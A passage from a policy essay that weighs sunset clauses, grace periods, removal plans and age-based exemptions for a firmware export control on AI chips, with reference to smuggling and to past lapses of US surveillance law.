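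This gap would be a serious problem for export enforcement, because smugglers most want the newest chips, which would lack the control. At 2.6-fold annual growth, chips sold in the past year supply about 62% of the world's AI computing power. If half of that came from a new generation that Congress had not yet named, and a third of those chips went abroad, about 10% of all AI computing power would be outside the United States in chips that the law didn't cover.

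Congress could add the generation to the law a year later and require owners to install new firmware. That would work for chips still with honest owners, but not for chips that had already reached China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher, told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs. He describes shell companies that import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. Many such shipments could happen in a gap of a few months.

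If keeping the control required a vote before each generation of chips, its supporters would have to win every time. Congress has forced similar votes on surveillance powers by giving them expiry dates. In 2008 it passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and it renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But Section 215 of the Patriot Act, another surveillance power, lapsed in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and the president couldn't agree on how to renew it.

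Section 215 shows that a sunset can end a power because lawmakers are deadlocked, not because most of them want it to end. Supporters of a chip control would say that a sunset is too risky when the next generation of chips is about to ship. A chipmaker that disliked the control might also delay a launch until the law lapsed, or lobby only to prolong the disagreement.

An expiry date set by the calendar would be harder to manipulate than one tied to a launch. Congress could make the requirement expire every three years but keep it in force for chips already sold. It could also give itself another year to act before new chips became exempt. An accidental lapse would then do little damage. But the extra year would reduce the pressure to decide, and lawmakers might routinely extend the law at the last minute.

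Legislators could also renew the provision without much thought. The defense bill is long and passes every year, and few members would reject it over one provision about chips. Renewal this way would technically be a new decision, but it might get no debate of its own. A separate vote would be a better test, though it would also make a deadlock more likely.

Publishing a removal plan would leave the control in place until somebody carried out the plan, so it would not create a gap. For a firmware control, the plan could specify who would sign the new firmware, how owners would get it, and what would happen to the servers and the records of chip locations. This would be particularly useful to small owners who bought their chips second-hand.

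If the plan had the manufacturer sign the removal firmware in advance, anyone who stole a copy could remove the controls from every chip that accepted it. Nvidia once accidentally released a driver that removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining, so this is a realistic risk. It would be safer to publish the procedure in advance and sign the firmware only when the controls were due to be removed. If the plan set a removal date, buyers who wanted unrestricted chips could wait for it, but without a date or a condition for removal, officials could leave the controls in place forever.

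Congress could also lift the requirement from the oldest chips first, for example by exempting each model eight years after its launch, when it would be much less valuable to a smuggler than the latest one. This would relieve second-hand owners of the requirement while keeping it for all new chips. It would not reassure people who fear a permanent control on frontier AI, because the newest generation would always have it.

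Of these options, a fixed expiry date with a separate vote and a grace period would probably give opponents the best chance of ending a control without weakening enforcement too much. It is still unlikely to end an export control soon, because each new generation includes another chip that the US government wants to keep out of China, so lawmakers would have the same reason to renew the control each time. Lawmakers might be less willing to renew a control adopted after a single AI accident if no further accident had happened by the second or third vote.
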